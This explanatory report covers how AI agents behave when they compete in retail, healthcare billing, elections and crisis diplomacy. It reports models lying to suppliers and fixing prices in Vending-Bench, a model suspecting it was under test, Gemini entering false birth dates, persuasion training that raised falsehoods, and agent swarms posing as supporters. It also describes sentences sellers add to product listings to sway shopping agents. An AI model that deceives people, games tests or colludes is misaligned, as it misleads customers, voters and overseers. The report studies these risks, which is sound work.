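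In this simulation, an agent doesn't need to lie to make money, since the most profitable model never did. But in early August, before Astra appeared, Opus 5 held the record, so a firm that chose by balance alone would have picked a model that cheated suppliers and neglected customers. The evidence on whether honesty reduces earnings is mixed. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post from May 2026, found that Opus 4.8 had dropped its predecessors' habits of lying about refunds and pressuring competitors, though it still fixed prices at times. It also earned less, but it did worse on a robotics test too, so its better conduct may not explain the lower earnings.

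Models may also behave differently in a simulation that they recognise. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 repeatedly considered whether it was being tested, and recalled details from the paper about the benchmark. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a trap. A model that thinks its suppliers are fictional may see less wrong in deceiving them, or it may behave better than usual because it suspects a test. The table is therefore a poor guide to how often these models would lie to real suppliers.

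In a later test by Andon Labs with real customers, newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each ran five small online businesses for 77 hours, starting with $1,000 per business. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, all 15 lost money. Google's Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it did not yet have, and twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date. The test shows that an agent can mislead people outside a simulation. It is weak evidence of how often agents would cheat customers, because the businesses made only 12 sales in total and the rules required easy refunds.

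### How sellers and platforms can steer shopping agents

A seller can take advantage of a buyer's agent without negotiating with it, by changing what the agent reads. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much this is worth. They showed language models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one of the descriptions. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

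Six of the added sentences or phrasings each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, so they looked equally powerful. But they were worth between 1.6% and 21.4% of the price. The strongest would let a seller charge about $21 more for a $100 pair of headphones.

Some of this may be sensible, since if it's true that 10,000 people have bought a product, it might be better. But one of the largest premiums came from writing "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" on one product and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other, which mean the same thing. The models also favoured whichever product came first, and the platform controls that order.

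The models made no real purchases, and some of them, such as GPT-4o, are now very old. They also had to answer with a single word, so they could not compare the products step by step. Newer agents with time to reason may be harder to sway.

Sellers and platforms together could have a worse effect than either alone. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a platform and six sellers that learned by trial and error. The platform decided how to rank the products, and the sellers decided how heavily to manipulate their descriptions and how much to bid for a good position. The shopping agent was a formula with fixed biases, including a strong preference for products near the top. Affonso based that preference partly on earlier tests. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of a list 77% of the time.

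The table shows consumer surplus, which here is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learns to exploit the agent | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The two effects reinforce each other, so the loss is more than twice the 17.4% it would be if they only added up. When the platform ranks by quality, the better sellers can afford more persuasive descriptions, and the agent still ends up with good products. When the platform sells the top positions, worse sellers can buy the positions where their manipulation works best. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

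Nobody in this simulation agreed to anything or even saw what the others were doing, so competition law would have trouble with it, as it does with tacit collusion between sellers. The agent is such a good target because its biases are consistent. Human shoppers may not all fall for the same trick, but a trick that works on one copy of a model will usually work on millions.

The 37% figure is only as reliable as the formula, though. The baseline is a platform that ranks purely by quality, but real platforms already sell prominent positions to sellers who want to reach human shoppers. The preference for top positions also accounts for most of the harm, since shoppers lost 29.4% with that bias alone. A developer might be able to remove much of this bias by having the agent read the list several times in different orders. Affonso's agent also never changes, while its opponents have 20,000 rounds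 to learn how to beat it.

### The flash crash of 2010

The standard example of instability across whole markets is a real event from 6 May 2010. That afternoon in New York, automated traders drove American share prices down and back up within about half an hour. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the day in a joint report that September. The trouble began with the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

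1. At 2:32, with markets already nervous about Greek government debt, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second and tries not to hold much for long, bought many of the contracts at first.
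3. Between 2:41 and 2:44, these traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. They also traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total, many of them with each other. Volume rose, so the fund company's program sold faster.
4. Other buyers withdrew. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The E-mini had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes.
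5. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.
6. Meanwhile, many automated traders in individual shares had shut down because of the sudden moves. With few sensible offers left, some orders went through at absurd prices, from a cent to $100,000 a share. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at least 60% away from the price a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled them.

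At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%. Most of the fall had reversed by 3:00.

The third step matters most because the program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling, when some of that volume came from traders repeatedly trading the contracts it had already sold. As a rough guide, if each contract it sold changed hands about 11 times within a minute, that would add enough volume for the program to sell another, since 9% of 11 is about 1. If contracts changed hands more often than that, its selling would speed up by itself.

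Some people question the regulators' emphasis on this one program. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with trying to mislead other traders that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and market manipulation, but not to causing the crash. In a 2017 study of the trading records, Kirilenko and three co-authors found that the high-frequency traders had not changed their behaviour when prices fell, so testing their software on ordinary days would have given no warning.

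More prosocial traders probably wouldn't have prevented this. A trader that kept buying as prices fell would have helped everyone else but risked large losses itself, and it couldn't have known whether the fall was a glitch or the start of a real crisis.

### What financial authorities expect from AI traders

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered the risks of AI that makes its own trading decisions. It worried that firms using similar models or data would take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also raised two possibilities closer to exploitation. A model might find weaknesses in other firms' trading software and use them in ways that amplify price swings, or it might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, without its managers intending or noticing this.

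These warnings were about the future. In a survey that the Bank and Britain's financial regulator had published a few months earlier, three quarters of financial firms used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked good data. In January 2026, a committee of the British Parliament called the British authorities' approach too passive and urged them to run AI-specific stress tests.

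Some experimental evidence suggests that agents may herd less than feared. In 2025, Hansen and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, put language models through a classic trading experiment in which each participant gets a private hint about what an asset is worth and sees what earlier participants did. The models relied on their own hints more than people do and copied others less, which should make bubbles less likely. But when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd when that was profitable. A trading firm would presumably give its agents that kind of instruction. The experiment was also a simulation, without the speed or borrowed money that make real crashes dangerous.

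### What circuit breakers can stop

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far too fast. The five-second pause in 2010 is good evidence that circuit breakers can work. It interrupted the loop between the programs and gave buyers time to see that the fall had no good cause. American regulators then extended the idea. Trading in a share now pauses for five minutes if the share would trade outside a band around its recent price and doesn't quickly return to the band. The whole stock market pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, pauses again at 13%, and closes for the day at 20%.

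Circuit breakers do much less when prices are falling for a real reason. The market-wide pause in trading took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and share prices kept falling for days afterwards.

Circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move sharply, can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, they paused trading in individual shares and funds 1,278 times. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they owned, partly because the pauses made that value hard to work out. In January 2016, China introduced a breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market twice in four days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before they were locked in. The authorities then suspended the breaker.

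A pause in trading helps with AI agents only if something changes before it ends, such as a person stepping in or the agents reconsidering and reaching different conclusions. If most of the agents share a model and similar instructions, they may all decide to keep selling.

Circuit breakers also exist only on organised exchanges and respond only to sudden changes in price. No similar safeguard protects a shopper whose agent always picks the top result, or a seller whose agent gets $38 for a $65 bike.

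## What happens when hospitals and insurers use AI against each other?

American hospitals earn more when their records show sicker patients, and insurers save money when they refuse or cut the resulting bills. Both sides now use AI in this contest. They disagree about how much AI has added to hospital bills and whether the extra charges are justified.

### How American hospitals get paid

After a hospital stay, a coder translates the patient's record into standard codes for diagnoses and treatments. The codes place the stay in a payment group, and the insurer usually pays a set amount for that group. Many groups have a higher-paying tier for patients with a complication or a second illness. Such patients tend to cost more to treat, and without the higher payment, hospitals would have a reason to turn them away.

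Suppose an insurer pays $20,000 for a bowel operation and $28,000 if the patient also had anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells. One low blood count in the record could then earn the hospital an extra $8,000, even if nobody treated the anaemia. Insurers pay for doctor visits in a similar way, with up to five payment levels based on how complex the visit was.

Insurers have several ways to hold payments down. For many treatments, they require prior authorisation (the doctor must get the insurer's approval first). They can also deny a bill after treatment, or pay it at a lower level than the hospital claimed (downcoding). Doctors and patients can appeal, but a patient who needs prior authorisation may have to wait for the outcome before starting treatment.

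Each insurer has its own rules about which procedures need prior authorisation. According to Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), four large insurers between them require it for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of those codes. But estimates suggest that prior authorisation cuts spending on care and drugs by as much as 5%.

### Where each side uses AI

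| Stage | Hospitals and doctors | Insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | Fill in requests and argue that a treatment is necessary | Sort requests and compare them with coverage rules |
| The visit | Record the conversation and draft the notes (AI "scribes") | – |
| Billing | Search records for billable diagnoses, and suggest or assign codes | Flag bills that look too high, or lower them automatically |
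| Appeal | Pick the denials most likely to be overturned and draft letters | Draft explanations of denials |

*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large insurers in which 37% used AI for prior authorisation and 44% for processing claims. In a survey of 43 non-profit health systems that autumn, 60% were testing or using AI scribes and 45% were testing or using software that assigns medical codes by itself. Both figures are probably higher now.

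Few of these tools are fully agents. An AI scribe drafts a note for a doctor to approve, and insurers say that a clinician reviews every denial made on medical grounds. Mello and colleagues worry that these reviews are often shallow, because the reviewer may be reading an AI-written summary and may be under pressure to follow the AI's recommendation.

### Why both sides buy the tools

A small game with invented numbers shows how the contest could escalate. Suppose an AI tool costs its owner 2 and transfers 5 to its owner from the other side. If both sides have one, the transfers cancel out and each side is 2 worse off than if neither had one. The table lists the hospital's payoff first.

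| | Insurer has no tool | Insurer has a tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital has no tool** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **Hospital has a tool** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

The hospital is better off by 3 if it buys an AI tool, whether or not the insurer has one. It gains 3 if the insurer has none, and its loss falls from 5 to 2 if the insurer has one. The same is true for the insurer, so both buy and, as in a prisoner's dilemma, both end up worse off than if neither had.

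Patients wait for the disputes to end and pay for the tools through premiums and bills, but they have no say in whether hospitals or insurers buy them. Suppose patients lose 1 for each tool bought. If both sides buy, patients lose 2, which raises the total loss from 4 to 6. Even if patients lost 100, each side would still do best by buying, because neither side's payoff includes the patients' loss.

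A truce between the two sides wouldn't necessarily help patients either. If the insurer accepted the higher bills and raised premiums to match, the hospital would gain 5, the insurer would lose nothing, and patients and employers would pay for it. Something close to this can happen at taxpayers' expense in Medicare Advantage, a programme in which the US government pays private insurers to cover mostly older people and pays more for members with more diagnoses. Fuller records therefore raise the insurer's income too, and some insurers share the gain with doctors (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025, *Policy brief*).

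In this game, the tools also do nothing except move money. If each tool also saved its owner 3 in staff time, both sides would get 1 instead of −2, and there would be nothing wrong with both buying. So the contest is a social dilemma for the two organisations only if the tools save less than they cost.

Estimates of how much time AI scribes save vary widely. The Peterson Health Technology Institute estimates that a scribe saves each doctor about two hours a year. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from GAO, the office that audits federal spending for Congress, cites a study in which doctors saved two minutes per appointment, which would be 50 hours a year for a doctor with 1,500 appointments. Scribes also seem to reduce burnout among doctors, which is valuable even if it never shows up in the accounts.

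### What insiders report

In January 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology, held a workshop for senior people from hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. The institute concluded in its April report that AI may have made prior authorisation cheaper for individual organisations but had not lowered costs for the whole system.

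Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated questions and answers multiply the messages about each request. One person from the hospital side complained that the queue keeps growing because bots never stop asking questions. These are the impressions of people in the industry who spoke on condition of anonymity, and the report includes no count of the messages.

The report's firmer numbers come from earlier research, including a 2024 study by Sahni and colleagues. It estimated that each round of submission costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the hospital or doctor $20 to $30, or $60 to $80 together. Automation should lower the cost of a round, but it also makes another round easier to start. If it halved the cost of a round but increased the number of rounds from one to three, the total cost of each request would rise to $90 to $120.

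The health research organisation KFF found that patients and doctors appeal only 12% of prior authorisation denials in Medicare Advantage, and that insurers fully or partly reverse 82% of the denials appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, that means 120 appeals and about 98 reversals, with 880 denials never challenged. People presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, so the unchallenged denials are probably less likely to be wrong. But if even a quarter of them would have been reversed on appeal, another 220 people didn't get treatment that their insurer should have covered.

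The best argument that the contest can help patients is that software that drafts appeals cheaply could recover much of the treatment insurers deny. A truce in which hospitals stopped appealing would hurt the patients who need that treatment. But AI also makes it cheaper to deny claims, and the figures don't show which effect is larger.

Insurers have responded to higher bills with downcoding. Since October 2025, for example, Cigna has automatically lowered many bills for the two most expensive levels of visit by one level, unless the records clearly support the higher one. Advisory Board (2026) puts the average reduction from such policies at about $50. Doctors who don't use AI may suffer most, because an insurer that cuts payments across the board also cuts theirs, though their bills never went up. They correspond to the side that loses 5 in the game. The Peterson report suggests that these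 doctors disproportionately work in small, rural and independent practices and hospitals.

Some organisations have tried working together. Optum Rx, a company that manages drug benefits, and the hospital group Cleveland Clinic tested a system that automatically checks requests against the insurer's rules. They reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials caused by missing information. The test was narrow and the two organisations measured the results themselves, but it does show that some disputes were over paperwork. Better information can prevent those disputes without either side giving up money it was entitled to.

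### Blue Cross's estimates and the hospitals' reply

The best-known estimates of the cost come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which has an interest in the results because its member companies pay the bills.

The association published its first estimates in March 2026 in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses claims from April 2022 to March 2025 to calculate what hospital stays would have cost if the share of patients with complications had stayed at its earlier level, and treats the difference from actual costs as the effect of coding. By this measure, coding explained about a fifth of a 9% rise in hospital costs per member between 2023 and 2024.

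The increase was uneven. The share of stays with a recorded complication rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest. The researchers then looked at anaemia after childbirth and at blood transfusions, a common treatment for it.

| Hospitals | Anaemia recorded, spring 2022 | Anaemia recorded, early 2025 | Transfusions, spring 2022 | Transfusions, early 2025 |
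|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in anaemia diagnoses | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

This looks like overcoding, though almost half of the rise could come from hospitals correcting earlier under-recording. The fast-growing hospitals began with about half the rate of the others, and the first 3.9 points of their 8.3-point rise only brought them up to the others' 2022 rate. Transfusions are also an imperfect check, because doctors usually treat milder anaemia with iron.

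An audit by one Blue Cross company provides stronger evidence. It examined maternity cases at a hospital system where recorded anaemia had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of admissions in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. Better record-keeping does not easily explain this, although the insurer did the checking itself and chose one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country.

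None of this shows that AI is the cause. Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by how fast their coding grew, not by whether they used AI, and the link to AI is based on timing. The national totals are even weaker evidence. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher…* says that AI-enabled coding "may be tied" to $663 million in hospital stays and $1.67 billion in outpatient care, but gives no method for either figure.

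People now usually quote the association's September estimate of $942 million. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that this estimate compares hospital stays in 2024 and 2025 with those in 2023. Secondary diagnoses account for $653 million of the total. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of a partial blockage rose by 55% and diagnoses of excess acid in the body by 33%, but again the association found no matching rise in treatment.

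The $942 million is the cost of the whole rise in complex coding, whatever caused it. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add…* (2026) reports that Luke Chalker, the association's head of data science, acknowledged several factors and said only that AI tools play a role. The cost per member is also small, at less than $5 a year, because Blue Cross companies cover more than 100 million people.

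Hospitals reject the accusation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that patients are older and have more chronic illness, that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals, and that AI makes records more accurate. It notes that an index of how sick hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. But that index averages the payment groups that hospitals report, so inflated coding would also raise it. An ageing population can't explain a jump in anaemia among women giving birth, or why the increase was so concentrated in certain hospitals.

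The hospitals' counter-argument is more convincing. The association cites a finding by Medicare's advisory commission that insurers' own upcoding, meaning the recording of more or worse diagnoses than the facts support, contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. It complains that insurers describe their members as sick when the government is paying and as healthy when the hospital bills arrive. This suggests that whichever side gains from diagnoses will find more of them, with or without AI, though it doesn't show that hospitals code honestly.

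### What independent studies of scribes find

Better evidence comes from comparing doctors before and after they get an AI scribe. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,565 doctors at the University of California San Francisco, 698 of whom started using one. Each week, the scribe users billed 1.81 more relative value units (the standard measure of a doctor's billable work) and saw 0.80 more patients, compared with their colleagues. Insurers didn't deny more of their bills.

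The extra billing by doctors who used AI scribes was worth about $3,044 per doctor per year at Medicare's rates. Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* quotes an editorial that puts the gains at 5.8% more relative value units and 2.8% more visits. So roughly half of the extra billing came from seeing more patients, which is useful work, and the other half came from billing more per visit. The study can't show whether the higher bills were accurate. Doctors also chose whether to use a scribe, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

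*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) reports a larger effect in a health network with six hospitals. Access to an AI scribe from the company Abridge raised each doctor's monthly billed work by about 20%, with five or six more appointments and about three more visits billed at the two highest levels. Abridge provided administrative support for the study, and some of the data come from its platform.

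Aslim and colleagues argue that the extra high-level visits reflect care that doctors really gave, because a scribe captures each visit more completely. This may be true, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because fuller notes can make an insurer pay more for the same care even when the bill is accurate. Insurers set many of their prices when doctors routinely left things out of their notes, so even honest, complete records can raise costs.

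*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, from the data company Trilliant Health, looked at six health systems that had adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new patients' visits billed at the top two levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points. The study had no comparison group, and the rules for coding visits changed in 2021, so it reveals little about the effect of AI. Trilliant argues that fraud is an unlikely explanation because unrelated health systems would have had to conspire. But many hospitals could overcode at the same time without conspiring if they bought the same product and its maker had tuned it to find billable diagnoses.

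Trilliant also cites an estimate that upcoding added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019 compared with earlier practice. That was before the current generation of AI scribes. AI appears to have sped up a contest between hospitals and insurers that was already under way.

To tell accurate coding from overcoding, an auditor would have to compare bills with what happened to the patients. The recordings that AI scribes make of conversations should make this easier, but the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps them for only 30 days, and GAO notes that some tools may not store them at all.

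### Incentives, not learned strategies

This contest is good evidence that organisations will use AI against each other when payment rules reward it, and that some of the harm falls on people who have no say. It is only weak evidence that agents learn to exploit one another, because people at hospitals and insurers chose these tools and decided what they should do, and none of the studies above describes a hospital's software and an insurer's software adapting to each other. The harm would be much the same if the tools learned nothing after installation.

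So more prosocial tools probably would not solve the problem. A coding tool that left out every untreated diagnosis would cost its hospital money, and the hospital would probably switch to another product. Honesty in a narrower sense would help, since a tool that proposed only diagnoses with clinical support would have prevented most of the cases that failed the anaemia audit. But most of the disputed money may come from correct diagnoses that don't affect the patient's care, and changing the payment rules would address those more directly.

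Mello and colleagues point out that tools for predicting whether an appeal will succeed may learn from the insurer's past decisions, which gives the insurer a reason to keep rejecting appeals. If an appeal costs a hospital $25 and recovers $100 when it succeeds, it is worth making only when the chance of success is above 25%. An insurer that rejects nearly all appeals for a few months might push the tool's estimate below that level. The hospital would then stop appealing, and the insurer could deny more claims at no extra cost.

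This is opponent shaping, in which one party takes account of how its actions change what the other learns. An insurer's agent rewarded for saving money could learn this strategy without anyone intending it. Mello and colleagues present this as a risk, not as something insurers have done.

### Beds, organs and diagnoses

Hospitals could also use agents to decide who gets treatment. The evidence on this is very thin and comes mostly from simulations and from human behaviour that agents might copy. Real deployments could turn out quite differently.

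Payment rules already affect patient care as well as billing. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) lists what a hospital can do when a rule makes some patients unprofitable: report them under a better-paid billing group, turn them away, keep them waiting, or change how intensively it treats them. If a hospital used AI agents to manage admissions and scored the agents on income or a performance target, they might do all of these things without being told to.

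Scarce organs would create a sharper conflict. Suppose two hospitals compete for donated livers, and each liver goes to the patient whose hospital reports the greater need. For every liver, one hospital has a patient who would gain 10 years of life and the other has a patient who would gain 4, and each hospital has the needier patient half the time. On average, per liver:

- if both agents report honestly, each hospital's patients gain 5 years
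- if one exaggerates, it gets every liver and its patients gain 7 years, while the other hospital's patients gain nothing
- if both exaggerate, the choice is random and each hospital's patients gain 3.5 years

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Exaggerating is better for a hospital's own patients whatever the other agent does, but when both exaggerate, 3 years of life are lost with every liver. Both agents would be loyal to their patients, which is what most people want from a doctor. An honest agent would do very badly against one that exaggerates.

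People have behaved this way without AI. In 2012, investigators in Germany found that doctors at several transplant centres had manipulated records to move their own patients up the liver waiting list. Blood tests, which play a large part in ranking patients, are harder to exaggerate than a written description, and doctors can check them. An agent that could only pass on verified results would have much less opportunity to cheat, however it was trained.

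Beds and supplies raise a similar problem, though here hospitals may act more from fear than greed. A hospital that expects others to hoard ventilators has reason to order more than it needs, and this over-ordering causes the shortage it feared. In 2020, American states bid against each other for ventilators and masks. AI agents that can reorder within seconds might do the same faster, but they could also share accurate figures on stocks more easily than people can.

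Teams of diagnostic agents are a different case, because they share a goal and have no rival to exploit. Their most likely failures are copying each other's errors and overlooking information that only one of them has. Suppose three agents vote on a diagnosis and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If the agents are copies that always agree, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, the same as a single agent.

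The closest tests of such diagnostic teams are the simulated sepsis tasks and Anthropic's experiments. In the sepsis tasks, groups of agents often caught fewer cases than a single agent. In Anthropic's experiments, most models failed to pool facts that only one agent held. The sepsis agents did not examine patients or discuss difficult cases with a doctor, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how a diagnostic team would perform on a ward.

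## What could go wrong when AI agents campaign, negotiate or advise governments?

An agent campaigning for a candidate can win votes by misleading people, and one advising a government can push it towards a war that neither side wants. The evidence on campaigns includes large experiments with real people, but nearly all the evidence on crises comes from games between models.

### When misleading voters pays

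Suppose two candidates are tied, and either can take 5 points from the other by telling voters something false. If both do it, they are tied again. If the candidates care only about votes, this isn't a social dilemma for them, because one candidate's gain is always the other's loss. Only the voters are worse off, since they choose based on false information.

The candidates lose too if lying uses up something they both need, such as voters' willingness to believe anything a politician says. Say that each candidate who lies costs both of them 3 in lost trust. Then:

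- if neither lies, both stay at 0
- if one lies, the liar gets 5 − 3 = 2 and the other gets −5 − 3 = −8
- if both lie, each gets −6

Each candidate does better by lying, whatever the rival does, so both lie and both end up at −6. An honest third candidate would suffer from the same distrust.

Fear of exposure may keep a candidate honest. If a lie wins 5 points when nobody exposes it and loses 10 when somebody does, it helps the candidate on average only if the chance of exposure is below one in three. AI could lower that chance, because rivals and journalists can watch a television advert but won't see what an agent told one voter in a private chat.

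Distrust can also help liars, because they can dismiss true evidence as fake. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that AI had generated a real photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally. That year, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno reported experiments with over 15,000 Americans in which politicians could win back some support by calling a true scandal misinformation. This worked against written reports of the scandal but not against video.

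### Models trained to win votes

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, with about 8 billion parameters each. In the election task, the model read the biography of a US congressional candidate and wrote competing campaign messages. Twenty simulated voters, all running on GPT-4o mini but with different personalities, commented on the messages and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning message and, in one version, to also predict the voters' comments. The other two tasks used Amazon products and news stories.

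This is naive learning with an audience's choices as the reward. Nobody rewarded the models for lying, and they were instructed to stay truthful.

The table shows results for the version that also learned from comments. The gain is the trained model's share of the audience's choices when competing with the untrained model, minus 50%. GPT-4o judged which messages were false or misleading.

| Task and model | Gain | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
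|---|---|---|---|
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Campaign messages also became more populist after training. They first described one candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution" and later as fighting "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

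Llama achieved a 4.9% gain in vote share while its disinformation rose by 26.2%, or about 1.3 more false messages in every 100. The paper's summary pairs the same gain with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but that figure comes from a different model.

If both candidates used the trained model, neither would have an advantage and voters would read more falsehoods, as in the example of the two lying candidates. But it isn't clear that the falsehoods won the votes. Llama became more popular on social media while its disinformation fell. With the simpler training method, Qwen misrepresented products over 50% more often, but its sales barely rose. The falsehoods may partly be a side effect of livelier writing, in which case a campaign could remove them without losing many votes.

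The simulated voters also differed from real ones because they had no long-standing party loyalty, never heard a rebuttal, and could not look anything up. El and Zou did not test the election task on people, but they did test the sales task, where people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

Other researchers have since found a similar trade-off in political conversations with real people. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its prompt by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Here too, the false claims may not be what persuaded people. The most persuasive models made more factual claims, and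 a model that makes more claims quickly probably gets more of them wrong.

### Groups of invented supporters

A campaign could also use agents to pose as its supporters. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns about "swarms" of agents that work together and imitate how people behave in groups. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) extends the warning to African democracies. Older networks of fake accounts often posted the same text repeatedly, which made them easy to spot, but a language model can give every account its own history, opinions and style.

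Suppose a local forum has 95 real members who each post once a day, and a campaign adds five agents that each post 20 times a day. The agents write 100 of the 195 daily posts, so a newcomer would think that most people there agree with the campaign. The agents are colluding to deceive people, so making the agents more cooperative with each other would not help.

Over four months ending in early 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit forum where people ask to have their minds changed, without telling the forum's users. Some accounts claimed to be a trauma counsellor or a rape survivor. A draft paper reported that the comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did. The researchers dropped their plans to publish after an outcry, so the result rests on that draft.

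Companies may already be building such systems for governments. In August 2025, two researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy about a system for running realistic AI personas. The documents included profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied building a bot network.

### How much has AI changed elections?

A conversation with an AI model can change how people feel about a candidate. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Rand and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Harris or Trump. The model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. In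 all three countries, the models made more false claims when they argued for right-wing candidates.

A real campaign would struggle to match this because the participants had agreed to take part, and most voters won't sit through a political chat. Ordinary campaigning also persuades very few people. When Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018, their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections was zero.

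Counts of AI content during the 2024 elections also suggest that it had little effect. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections. It saw no sign that they had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections.

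These counts would miss private chats and any undetected personas, and they date from when models were much weaker. Coordinated accounts can matter even without advanced AI. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner. The documents they released described networks of accounts and paid influencers, but did not establish that AI agents ran the accounts.

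### Why suspicious states escalate

Candidates mislead voters because they want to win. States can end up at war even if both prefer peace, because each fears being attacked first. The table shows an invented example in which two states, A and B, can hold back or mobilise for an attack, with A's payoff listed first.

| | B holds back | B mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | −10, 3 |
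| **A mobilises** | 3, −10 | −2, −2 |

Peace is the best outcome for both, so this is a Stag Hunt. If A thinks B will mobilise with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4 − 14p from holding back and 3 − 5p from mobilising. A does better by mobilising if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. B is in the same position, so seeing A take precautions gives B more reason to mobilise too.

Short decision times make this more dangerous. Suppose a warning raises A's estimate of p from 5% to 20%. With a day to check, A might find a mistake and return to 5%, but with only ten minutes, it must decide while its estimate is still 20%. In September 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

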